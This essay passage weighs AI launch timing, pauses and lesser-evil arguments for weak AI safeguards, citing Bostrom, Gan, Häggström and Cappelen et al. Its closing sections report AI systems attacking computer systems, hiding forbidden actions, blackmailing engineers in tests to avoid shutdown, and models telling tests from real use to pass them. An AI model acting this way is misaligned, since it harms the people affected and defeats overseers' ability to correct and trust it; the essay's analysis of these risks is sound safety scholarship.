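| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

In the middle column, both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch, while rates in between favour a long wait. When progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and when it is very fast, the system is soon safe enough that there is little reason to wait any longer.

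The result for slow progress disappears if people care somewhat less about years in the distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At a rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the 97 percent threshold drops to about 44 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 1 percent yearly progress, the best wait then rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once becomes best again. The paper therefore supports launching early despite slow progress only under certain assumptions about how much a very long or very good future life is worth.

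Bostrom's figure of 40 years also assumes that medicine won't greatly improve without superintelligence. He tests a case in which death rates fall sharply before the launch, and some of the best waiting times become several years longer. A reader objected that Bostrom grants that such a fall could postpone the best launch date considerably but never estimates how likely it is.

### A short pause, and a rule for ending it

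The pace of safety work may change once a dangerous system exists. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

He assumes that deployment risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years after the system exists and 25 percent for the year after that, which cuts the risk by almost half in 16 months. Progress then slows to 5 or 10 percent a year, and later to 2 percent. In a version where the system is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause is about nine months for a starting risk of 20 percent. For a starting risk of 50 percent, it is 16 months, the full period of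 fast progress.

Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until the system exists, then hold it back briefly before full deployment. In many of his cases it is even best to speed up the first stage, so that the more productive second stage comes sooner. This advice assumes a burst of safety progress once the system exists. If methods for controlling a powerful system instead take years of slow theoretical work, hurrying towards it would leave less time for that work.

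His last model adds safety tests, which again allow the kind of learning that made waiting worthwhile for the forest owner. The system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Its chance of failing a test equals its true risk at that moment. A single test before any safety work would lower the estimated risk to about 20 percent if the system passed and raise it to about 80 percent if it failed.

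When such tests are available, the best plan is a rule that permits a launch after enough good results and requires more work after bad ones, rather than a fixed launch date. In one of Bostrom's cases, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, with slightly more risk at launch. Developers who follow the rule can release a safe system sooner because they no longer have to treat it as if it might be dangerous.

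The rule works only if dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones and the people in charge act on the results. Models can already sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which might let a dangerous one pass. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, testing would give no reason to wait or to launch.

### Do only existing people count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation in Bostrom's paper gives no weight to future generations, or to most of what living people want besides their own long and pleasant lives. He guesses that few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström would also require consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

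Bostrom says that he is leaving future generations for later work and that his analysis implies no particular policy. Häggström regards this as a way of making a bold case while keeping a modest one to retreat to. The complaint is partly fair, because more people will see a line like "swift to harbor, slow to berth" than the qualifications around it. But it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong for the people it covers.

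Readers made similar objections when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit wrote that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that the model treats the patient's own preferences as irrelevant to the surgery. Bostrom replied that a view limited to existing people can be one component of a fuller ethical view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also said that studying a trade-off doesn't settle who should make the decision.

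Oliver Habryka argued that the ethical premise determines the answer almost by itself. By the same reasoning, he wrote, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people alive now than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. Another reader cited survey research in which people, when asked plainly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Neither the spending nor the survey research shows that people give future generations no weight, and even a modest weight changes the result considerably.

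One reader recalculated the waiting model, assuming people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to improve the odds for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away. The delay cut the deployment risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent, and reduced expected remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,008.

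That is a large gain in safety, but the harm from waiting would fall unequally. At Bostrom's death rate, about a quarter of those now alive would die during the 11 years, most of them old or ill. More than half would die during a 30-year wait, which Binder's model suggests when the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. But he acknowledges that very long delays can be best when all future generations count, as he concluded in 2003.

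Another reader pointed out that the calculation would treat a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as killing a random 97 percent of people for certain, provided the survivors got their 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he had calculated when life expectancy rises and had not called such a risk acceptable, and that there may be moral reasons to treat the two cases differently. He thereby conceded that life expectancy can't settle whether a launch is permissible.

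### Does the time make the system safer?

Binder and Bostrom both assume that safety improves while people wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when nobody knows how much protection safety research produces. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, researching stronger models and researching safety.

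One proposal Gan examines is a pause during which all the computing power goes to serving customers. With nobody doing safety research, the company learns nothing that would protect later models, and existing models stay in use and can still cause harm. Following Bostrom, Gan calls the danger from running a model "state hazard" and the danger from moving to a stronger one "step hazard". Merely slowing development adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

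Gan's main example draws on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, going at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. To keep the monthly risk close to 1 percent, safety research would have to halve the final model's danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if the AI company devoted all its computing power to safety.

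Suppose competition from rivals limits the company's delay to 12 months, giving it 30 months in total. It can stay within both this limit and its risk limit only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the example assumes. No one has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator who promises both low risk and a short delay may be promising something impossible.

A delay can greatly reduce risk when safety research is productive enough. Gan considers a company that first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the development path it would have taken without the delay. Its computing power quadruples each year, so after a one-year delay it needs only an eighth of its capacity for work that would have taken half. It can put the rest into more safety research. At the lowest research productivity for which this plan works, the risk of catastrophe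 is 8 percent instead of 75.

The plan puts the delay at the start, whereas Bostrom would save it for the end. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive, but points out that a late pause can't undo harm from AI systems already running. In Bostrom's models, the AI itself can cause catastrophe only at launch, which makes an early pause look less useful than it might be. The better timing depends on how dangerous the intermediate systems are and how much the work on them carries over to stronger ones.

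### Who controls the timing?

All these models assume that someone picks the launch date. Bostrom grants that nobody fully controls it, and he compares three ways of getting a pause. In one, a leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, which would cover at most half of the 16-month pause in Bostrom's example. If a rival might launch a fatal system first, that chance also adds to the background risk and raises the deployment risk a developer would accept.

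A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom thinks it more likely to turn into bureaucracy or push AI development into the military. An international ban would leave fewer places for development to continue, but it would need stronger enforcement and be harder to end. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as a temporary halt to large training runs in the United States and China, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle.

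Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or even an unsuccessful campaign for one, could backfire. If people ignore the campaigners' warnings and no disaster comes, the campaigners lose credibility. Some may turn to violence, and opinion may become too polarised to allow careful rules. AI companies may unite against their critics, play down the danger and sideline safety researchers. Governments may conclude that AI is a strategic prize and race harder for it. The campaign could also lead to poor regulation that slows useful products and replaces real safety work with paperwork.

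During a pause, developers may also continue in secret, or the work may move to less careful companies and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift work to military projects with less public oversight. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and the dispute could lead to conflict. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, the end of the pause could bring a sudden leap in capability, and people would have had no practice with weaker systems.

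Even a pause that holds has dangers. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. It prolongs exposure to the AI that already exists and to other threats that better AI might reduce. It could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over limited resources. The enforcement apparatus could push society towards totalitarianism. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

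Rerunning Bostrom's model each year would not lead to endless postponement as long as safety keeps improving, since each year brings the risk closer to the launch threshold. One reader had feared that each new calculation would call for the same wait. The people in charge could still put off the launch every time the date arrived, but Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single developer or an international body controlled the decision.

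On LessWrong, another reader replied that several items on the list describe pauses that fail. The reader argued, for example, that a successful pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms, and that the race between countries is already under way. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses the list to argue that a well-run pause would be harmful. Bostrom's claim is narrower, and he adds that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. Campaigners can't choose whether they will get a good pause or a bad one, so they have to weigh the chances of each.

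## When is it morally permissible to back the lesser evil?

The calculations so far show which choice is likely to avert more harm. That choice may still be wrong, since some ways of averting harm are impermissible. Suppose the disclosure bill would cancel a state law that lets injured people sue AI companies, and the legislator promised her voters to defend that law. Voting for the bill would break her promise and take away a protection people rely on. To justify her vote, she would need a lesser-evil justification, the claim that an otherwise wrong act is permissible because every available alternative is much worse.

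Many votes for weak safeguards need no lesser-evil justification. Voting for a bill that slightly lowers a danger and harms nobody isn't an evil, although it may still be the wrong choice if something better was available. The justification matters when backing a safeguard means cancelling people's rights, vouching for an unsafe product, or helping to build the dangerous thing itself, as researchers do when they join an AI company they distrust.

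### What a lesser-evil justification requires

In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a siding where it will kill one. Most people think she may turn it. Her act meets the usual conditions for a lesser-evil justification: it prevents much more harm than it causes, it is likely to work, and she cannot save the five in a less harmful way.

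Meeting these conditions isn't always enough. Nearly everyone condemns a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and transplants his organs into five dying ones, although the numbers are the same. One explanation, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, is that the surgeon uses the patient's body to save the others, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five workers even if the siding were empty. The legislator's case lies between these two. If the companies accept disclosure only in exchange for an end to lawsuits, she has to trade away injured people's legal claims to get it. But taking away a legal claim requires much less justification than taking a life.

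In politics, the requirement that no less harmful option exists is usually the hardest to meet, because holding out is also an option. Supporters who compare a weak measure only with doing nothing have therefore not yet given a lesser-evil justification. In the earlier example of a threat to eight billion people, accepting disclosure would break her promise but avert 408 million expected deaths. Holding out averts even more if the weak offer stays open, so she would be breaking her promise to get a worse result. If the offer lapses, accepting averts 120 million more expected deaths than holding out, which far outweighs the promise.

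Philosophers also disagree about whether a person who is justified in choosing the lesser evil must do so. Frowe, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that she ordinarily must, because people have a duty to rescue others unless the rescue would require too great a sacrifice or violate someone's rights. The more common view is that a bystander who may divert a trolley from five workers toward one may also leave it alone. Defenders of this view can say that the reasons on each side are too different to weigh precisely, like the reasons for living near an ageing parent and for taking a good job abroad. A slightly higher salary wouldn't settle that choice, and a sixth worker on the track might not settle the bystander's, though a hundred probably would. Both sides should therefore agree that refusing the lesser evil is wrong when the threat is severe enough, as long as the other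 conditions hold.

### How a severe threat can override a prohibition

Consequentialists judge acts entirely by their results, so for them the least bad option is always right. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. The strictest, such as Immanuel Kant, allow no exceptions. Others accept a threshold, so a prohibition no longer applies when the results of obeying it would be terrible enough. They might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand from a hidden nuclear bomb. In some versions, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes far less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

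The size of the catastrophe therefore matters here, although it made no difference to the legislator's choice between two safeguards. A larger threat can justify a more serious wrong, because a higher death toll doesn't make breaking a promise any more wrong.

This principle is dangerous when held by people who believe that everyone may die. By their estimates, the stakes are high enough to override almost any prohibition, including those against lying to the public or rigging a vote. The other conditions are the main restraint on them. A campaigner who wants to lie has to show that the lie is likely to reduce the danger and that honest campaigning wouldn't do as well. Lies often fail both tests, since people who discover one may stop listening to warnings altogether.

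Nobody has a convincing account of where the threshold lies. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, examines the idea that consequences override the rule against killing once a certain number of lives are at stake, and his work is the source of a puzzle about it. Suppose that killing an innocent person becomes permissible when it would save 1,000 people, and 999 are in danger. Someone could drag one more person into danger, kill the innocent person and save all 1,000. It is hard to believe that adding a potential victim could make the killing right. Political advocates can rarely put more people in danger, but they can exaggerate a threat, and a threshold gives them a reason to do so when the threat falls just short of it.

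### Settling for less at the same price

Sometimes a person settles for a weak safeguard when a strong one would require the same sacrifice. This raises a puzzle that the philosopher Joe Horton called the All or Nothing Problem. In the version that Pummer (2019) discusses in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, two children face a deadly threat. A passer-by can do nothing, or she can sacrifice her arms to save either one child or both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large, but saving only one child seems wrong because she could save both with the same sacrifice.

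Suppose she dislikes one of the children and isn't going to save both. Horton observed that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, it seems a person ought to do the permissible one. It follows that she ought to save neither child, which can't be good advice.

Horton argues that her willingness to sacrifice her arms removes her excuse. If she would give them up for one child, she can't cite them as the reason for abandoning the other. She therefore ought to save both, and failing that, she ought to save one. Pummer raises two objections. First, nobody could ever go beyond the call of duty by making a sacrifice for others, because everyone who makes one was willing to and so, on Horton's view, had to. Second, if two passers-by behave identically and keep their arms, but only one was ever willing to lose them, only she would have done wrong, so the more selfish person would have the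 weaker obligation.

Pummer rejects the principle that produced the bad advice. He imagines two buttons, each of which drops whoever presses it into a pit of red-hot coals. One button saves a hundred children, and the other saves the same hundred and also saves another child from losing a foot. Nobody has to press either. Pressing the button that saves only the hundred is wrong, because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason. According to the principle, a person who won't press the better button must let a hundred children die. Pummer finds this absurd and instead proposes a conditional permission, under which saving only the hundred is wrong but is permissible given that the person isn't going to do better.

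Failing to save the second child is still wrong, despite the conditional permission. A critic can truthfully tell the passer-by that she should have saved the second child, and a friend who knows she won't save the second can still encourage her to save the first.

Suppose the legislator can bring only one bill to a vote. She has the support to pass either testing or disclosure, and she will lose her seat whichever she passes. If she chooses disclosure because a rival wrote the testing bill, she does wrong. But if she really isn't going to bring the testing bill to a vote, it is permissible for her to bring the disclosure bill, and the people it protects have no reason to wish she had done nothing.

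Holding out for a better safeguard seldom requires the same sacrifice as accepting a weaker one. It may take years and leave the public with nothing. If backing the testing bill would demand much more of a legislator than backing the disclosure bill, or would probably fail, choosing disclosure may not be wrong. If she could back either bill without any sacrifice, doing nothing is no longer permissible. She ought to back testing, and if she won't, she ought to back disclosure. She also has less right than a passer-by to stay out of it, because she took a job that includes protecting the public.

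Pummer's answer also limits how far someone may lower her standards. If a passer-by could save one, two or three children at the same sacrifice to herself, but won't save all three, she may save two or none, but not just one. Similarly, if a legislator has ruled out mandatory testing but could get independent audits with the same effort as the weakest bill, she should back audits or nothing rather than the weakest bill.

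### What people could do and what they would do

In his answer, Pummer assumes that the person won't do the best thing, even though that is her own choice. Philosophers disagree about how far a person should plan around her own future failings.

The usual example is Holly Smith's Professor Procrastinate, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no job. She could write them, but if she agrees, she won't. Actualists say she should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing.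 Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

Following possibilism can lead to disaster. If the student's life depended on the comments, a possibilist would still say that the professor has a duty to agree, even though the student would die as a result. Possibilists answer that the professor also has a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write the comments. Actualism, by contrast, lets people escape their duties by being unreliable. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, yet actualists have to say that he should kill one today.

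The legislator could easily be in Professor Procrastinate's position. In the earlier calculation, if the weak offer stays open and she has a 40 percent chance of getting testing, holding out scores 5.4 and accepting scores 5.1. Suppose she has that 40 percent chance if she works for testing for three years, but she knows she will lose interest a month after voting no, which cuts the chance to 5 percent. Holding out then scores only 3.3. An actualist would tell her to accept disclosure, while a possibilist would tell her to vote no and do the work.

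The claim that the strong option is unrealistic is therefore an actualist premise. People who make it usually mean that testing won't pass, though they talk as if it couldn't. Whether the claim is a good reason depends on whose choices make it true. The legislator can't cast her colleagues' votes, so even a possibilist may treat their opposition as a fact if nothing she does will change it, but she can't treat her own opposition that way. If hers is the missing vote, then in saying that testing can't pass she is only describing how she will vote. Similarly, a committee chair who refuses to schedule the testing bill and calls it unrealistic is describing his own decision. He can't use that refusal as an excuse, even though it may give the legislator a good reason to accept disclosure.

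It is harder to judge whether a better safeguard is realistic when it depends on a group. Suppose ten legislators would each vote for a testing bill if the other nine did, but each correctly expects the others to refuse. None of them can pass the bill alone, though the ten together could pass it immediately. Each can still announce that she will vote for it if nine others will. She isn't entitled to call testing unrealistic until she has tried something like that.

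Some philosophers take a middle position called securitism, on which a future act counts as an option only if the person's present decision can ensure that she will do it. The legislator can't use her short attention span as an excuse if she can commit herself to the long campaign now, by hiring staff for it or announcing it publicly. But if nothing she does today would ensure that she sticks with it, she may take that weakness into account in her plans.

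An adviser is in a different position. A friend who knows that the professor won't write the comments should tell her to decline. Possibilists can accept this, because the friend has to give the advice that will work out best given what she will actually do, even if that means misstating her duty. Likewise, an ally who urges the legislator to take the disclosure bill may be giving good advice, even if the legislator ought to have kept fighting.

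### "If I don't, someone else will"

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes a chemist called George who is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably push the research harder. Taking the job would support George's family and slow the work down.

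Utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with well-being, would tell George to take the job. Williams objects as much to how obvious they find this as to the answer itself. He thinks they leave out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do, and he connects this idea with integrity. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and he would have to set that opposition aside because of what another chemist would do in his place.

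Consequentialists reply that George would be putting his clean conscience ahead of the lives of the people whom the other man's weapons kill. Williams anticipated this charge of squeamishness. He pointed out that those who make it add no new fact to the case and are only inviting George to see his own feelings as a utilitarian would. That answer is fair, but it does nothing for the victims. In a companion case, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them himself. Williams is readier to accept that the utilitarian answer might be right in this case, though he denies that it is obvious. Integrity apparently matters less when more lives depend on setting it aside.

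Jonathan Glover accepted the consequentialist premise that an action isn't wrong if it would "genuinely make no difference", in the words of Pomona College's course notes on his work, *Making No Difference* (2021). But he thought the argument was overused. His *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) lists effects that a scientist in George's position is likely to miss. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere. Refusing on principle may lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, whereas a less scrupulous applicant who lost the job would only complain about the shortage of posts. Refusing also leaves him free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he will have to deceive people for years, and the habit of deceiving may spread to the rest of his life.

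These effects aren't always decisive. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might have good enough reasons to take the job.

Glover also warns against treating a small share of a harm as no harm. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later, each instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. Votes work differently because a bill either passes or fails, so one vote may change nothing. But a vote for a losing side can keep up its supporters' morale and persuade others that it might win next time. Voting for a doomed testing bill may therefore make a later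 one more likely to pass.

### Guilt after the right choice

The political theorist Michael Walzer thinks a politician can make the right choice and still do wrong. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he imagines a leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel because the man probably knows where bombs are hidden in the city's apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order but is still guilty of a moral crime. He wants people in power who will sometimes do such things and recognize their guilt.

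Consequentialists reply that if the order was the best option, the leader did nothing wrong and has nothing to feel guilty about. They may still want leaders to feel guilty, because guilt makes them slower to give such orders. Walzer found this unsatisfying, since a leader who knew his guilt was merely useful would have little reason to feel it. The disagreement affects what the legislator should do after the vote. If Walzer is right, she owes the people who lost their right to sue at least an admission that she wronged them, and perhaps an effort to restore the right. A consequentialist would recommend either only if it did some good.

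In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), Hannah Arendt warned that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. She was thinking of people who kept their posts in Nazi Germany and later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. They had accepted one anti-Jewish measure after another on the grounds that refusing would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible.

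A consequentialist can rightly say that these officials calculated badly, because each counted the effects of the next measure and ignored how his cooperation made the following one easier. But Arendt's warning also applies to the person doing the calculation. Every compromise changes what she considers normal and so distorts her next estimate. Before voting, the legislator could write down why the bill is inadequate and what would make her withdraw her support, then give the note to a colleague who opposes the deal. If she later defends the bill as good enough, the colleague can show her what she wrote.

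### Compromises that nobody should make

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that people should never agree to a compromise that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation, even for the sake of peace. He calls such compromises rotten. His examples include the American constitution's acceptance of slavery and the Allies' agreement at Yalta to send Soviet citizens home by force. He judges other compromises on their merits. He defends the wartime alliance with Stalin against Hitler, and he criticises sectarians who regard every compromise as a betrayal.

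A weak disclosure bill isn't rotten in this sense, and almost none of the other AI safeguards that critics have called sell-outs are either. A deal would be rotten if it secured strict testing by giving the government new powers to persecute a minority.

Consequentialists object that an absolute ban could leave more people living under cruelty, if refusing the deal led to an even worse regime. They might still support a nearly absolute rule, because negotiators under pressure are poor judges of when an exception is worth making. The threat of extinction is the hardest case for Margalit's ban. If a rotten compromise were the only way to prevent everyone's death, including the deaths of those it would humiliate, many deontologists would say the stakes were high enough to override the ban. But a negotiator is very unlikely to know that it is the only way.

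### Risking the lives of people who have not agreed

AI developers sometimes defend themselves with a lesser-evil argument, but the people who bear the risk have no say. Häggström points out that even the reckless taxi driver in his analogy asks the passengers before trying to jump the bridge. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks the lack of consent, the far greater stakes and the unknown probability of disaster all give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

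Häggström finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Three physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They found this very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. In 2023, OpenAI concluded in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. The company added that more research was needed, but released the model. Neither disaster happened, but Häggström thinks the people in charge took the risk without knowing that it was safe.

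Häggström thinks developers are motivated partly by the beliefs that someone else will build the technology if they don't and that humanity will be better off if they build it first. He says distrust of DeepMind helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each group of founders may have been right about its rivals, but the result was more companies in the race. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He says these motives explain the behaviour but don't excuse it. The developers resemble the ten legislators who each call testing unrealistic, except that the developers' predictions about one another endanger everybody else.

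A consequentialist could answer that consent isn't always necessary. The bystander doesn't ask the worker on the siding before she turns the trolley. If a careful company's release lowered the total risk, it would make people safer whether or not they had agreed to it, and giving everyone a veto would leave them in greater danger. This is a good argument if the release does lower the risk, but the company makes that estimate itself and profits from concluding that it does.

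A legislator who settles for disclosure also leaves people exposed to a danger they never accepted. But her voters chose her to make such decisions and can remove her at the next election, which the public can't do to the head of an AI company.

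## Can an inadequate safeguard be worse than none?

A weak safeguard can be worse than none, although the calculations so far assume that it removes at least a little of the danger. It can do direct harm, as one dengue vaccine did to some of the children who received it. It can also lower one risk while changing people's behaviour in a way that raises another. If the disclosure bill would do more harm than good, the legislator should vote against it even if she had no hope of ever getting testing.

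### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) think much of the work on AI safety may be worse than none. In *AI Safety*, they describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker should refuse, because although chalk normally makes climbing safer, here it will only get her higher before she falls, so that she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

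Their argument about AI, which the journal Philosophical Studies published in 2025, has four premises:

1. AI will have a safety failure sooner or later.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

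It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and they ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think the argument would work with various other definitions.

The argument that an inadequate safeguard can be worse than none applies to safeguards that let AI developers carry on, such as training that makes a model behave well enough to sell. It doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions, since a sterile scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time and locking a door doesn't make burglars stronger. It also doesn't apply to a pause in AI development, which keeps developers from going further.

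### Three ways to resist the argument

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, since the longer the gap between them, the more powerful AI will be when the next one comes. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can get. Safety also requires more precision as it gets closer to perfect, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without any precision. Optimists may hope that AI itself will help improve safety, but then protection and danger would both grow, and the balance between them would fluctuate. The danger would have to exceed the protection only once to cause a disaster, and the later that happened, the worse the disaster would be.

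Other critics accept that a failure will come but want to soften it, as a net would soften the climber's fall. The three philosophers answer that softening a catastrophe takes even more precision than preventing one, and that some damage, such as death, is irreversible. Such measures may also make the timing of failures less predictable, and the extra harm from late failures could exceed the harm avoided in early ones. But the philosophers accept that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could use them both to avoid falling and to slow a fall.

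A third group objects to looking only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but it is still obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming whatever people do, since a superintelligent system might ignore humanity. They add that safe-looking AI could attract more funding and bring the catastrophe forward.

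The village example weakens the argument more than they acknowledge, because it shows that minimising the size of the first failure is the wrong goal. A smaller first failure is better only if the larger ones don't happen anyway.

### Is failure certain?

Much depends on the first premise, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI grows steadily more powerful, so that a failure in year n does n units of damage, and safeguards cut the chance of failure each year from 50 percent to 10 percent. The first failure then comes in year 10 on average instead of year 2, so the safeguards make its expected damage five times as large.

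Now suppose that after every year without a failure, there is some chance that researchers find a lasting solution, which ends the danger. If f is the yearly chance of failure and s the yearly chance of a solution, the expected damage from the first failure is

f/(f + s − fs)²

| Yearly chance of a lasting solution | Expected damage without safeguards | Expected damage with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
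| 0% | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The safeguards break even when the yearly chance of finding a solution is about 18 percent. They delay any failure and so make it bigger, but they also leave more time to find the solution. At 20 percent, the chance that AI ever fails is 83 percent without safeguards and 36 percent with them. If damage grew with the square of the number of years, the break-even point would be about 36 percent. Someone who thinks a solution is unlikely and expects the damage to grow steeply should therefore take the climber example seriously, even without being certain of failure.

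Fallible people and equipment don't make failure certain, however. If the yearly risk stayed above some fixed level forever, a failure would eventually come. But a risk that starts at 10 percent and halves every year adds up to only about 19 percent over all time, even though safety is never perfect. The question is whether safety can improve at anything like that rate.

Two of the three authors have since looked at how failure might be avoided. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examined four stories in which humanity survives AI, two of which involve a plateau in its progress. In a later reply to critics, they repeated their doubts about the story in which people align very powerful systems. Those doubts are a reason to choose one of the upper rows of the table, but not necessarily the first.

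### Would an early failure help?

The climber who breaks a few bones presumably goes home. AI companies might instead fix whatever caused their first disaster and carry on. They would then reach the dangerous stage anyway, after thousands of deaths. Refusing safeguards therefore helps only if the first disaster makes people stop or become much more careful.

People also have to survive a disaster for it to prompt better safeguards. A system that can kill 10,000 people may be able to kill far more, so there may be no stage at which it is dangerous enough to frighten everyone but too weak to do worse. Cappelen and colleagues concede that if there is a limit to how bad things can get, their argument holds only up to the point where people might not survive a disaster. Beyond that point, an inadequate safeguard at least gives them more time.

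Developers can learn from small failures without removing their safeguards. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's AI model Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside AI models, now puts much of its effort into finding out why. These incidents happened to companies that were already using safeguards.

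They can also learn from failures that harm nobody. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its safety training in response.

Politicians may need a stronger shock than engineers do, but the announcement of Mythos was enough to move Representative Trahan, and it killed no one. Letting thousands of people die as a warning would have to be justified as the lesser evil, and that would be hard to do while tests and smaller incidents could still provide the same warning.

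### False reassurance

A weak safeguard can also do harm by making people think they are safer than they are. They may then drop other precautions or stop asking for a better safeguard.

Anthropic found that one kind of safety training could have this effect. Its tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could get what it wanted by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more examples of this kind it fell to 1 percent.

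The training did not, however, reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who would have held back a model with a 22 percent failure rate might release one with a 1 percent rate that is nearly as dangerous in practice.

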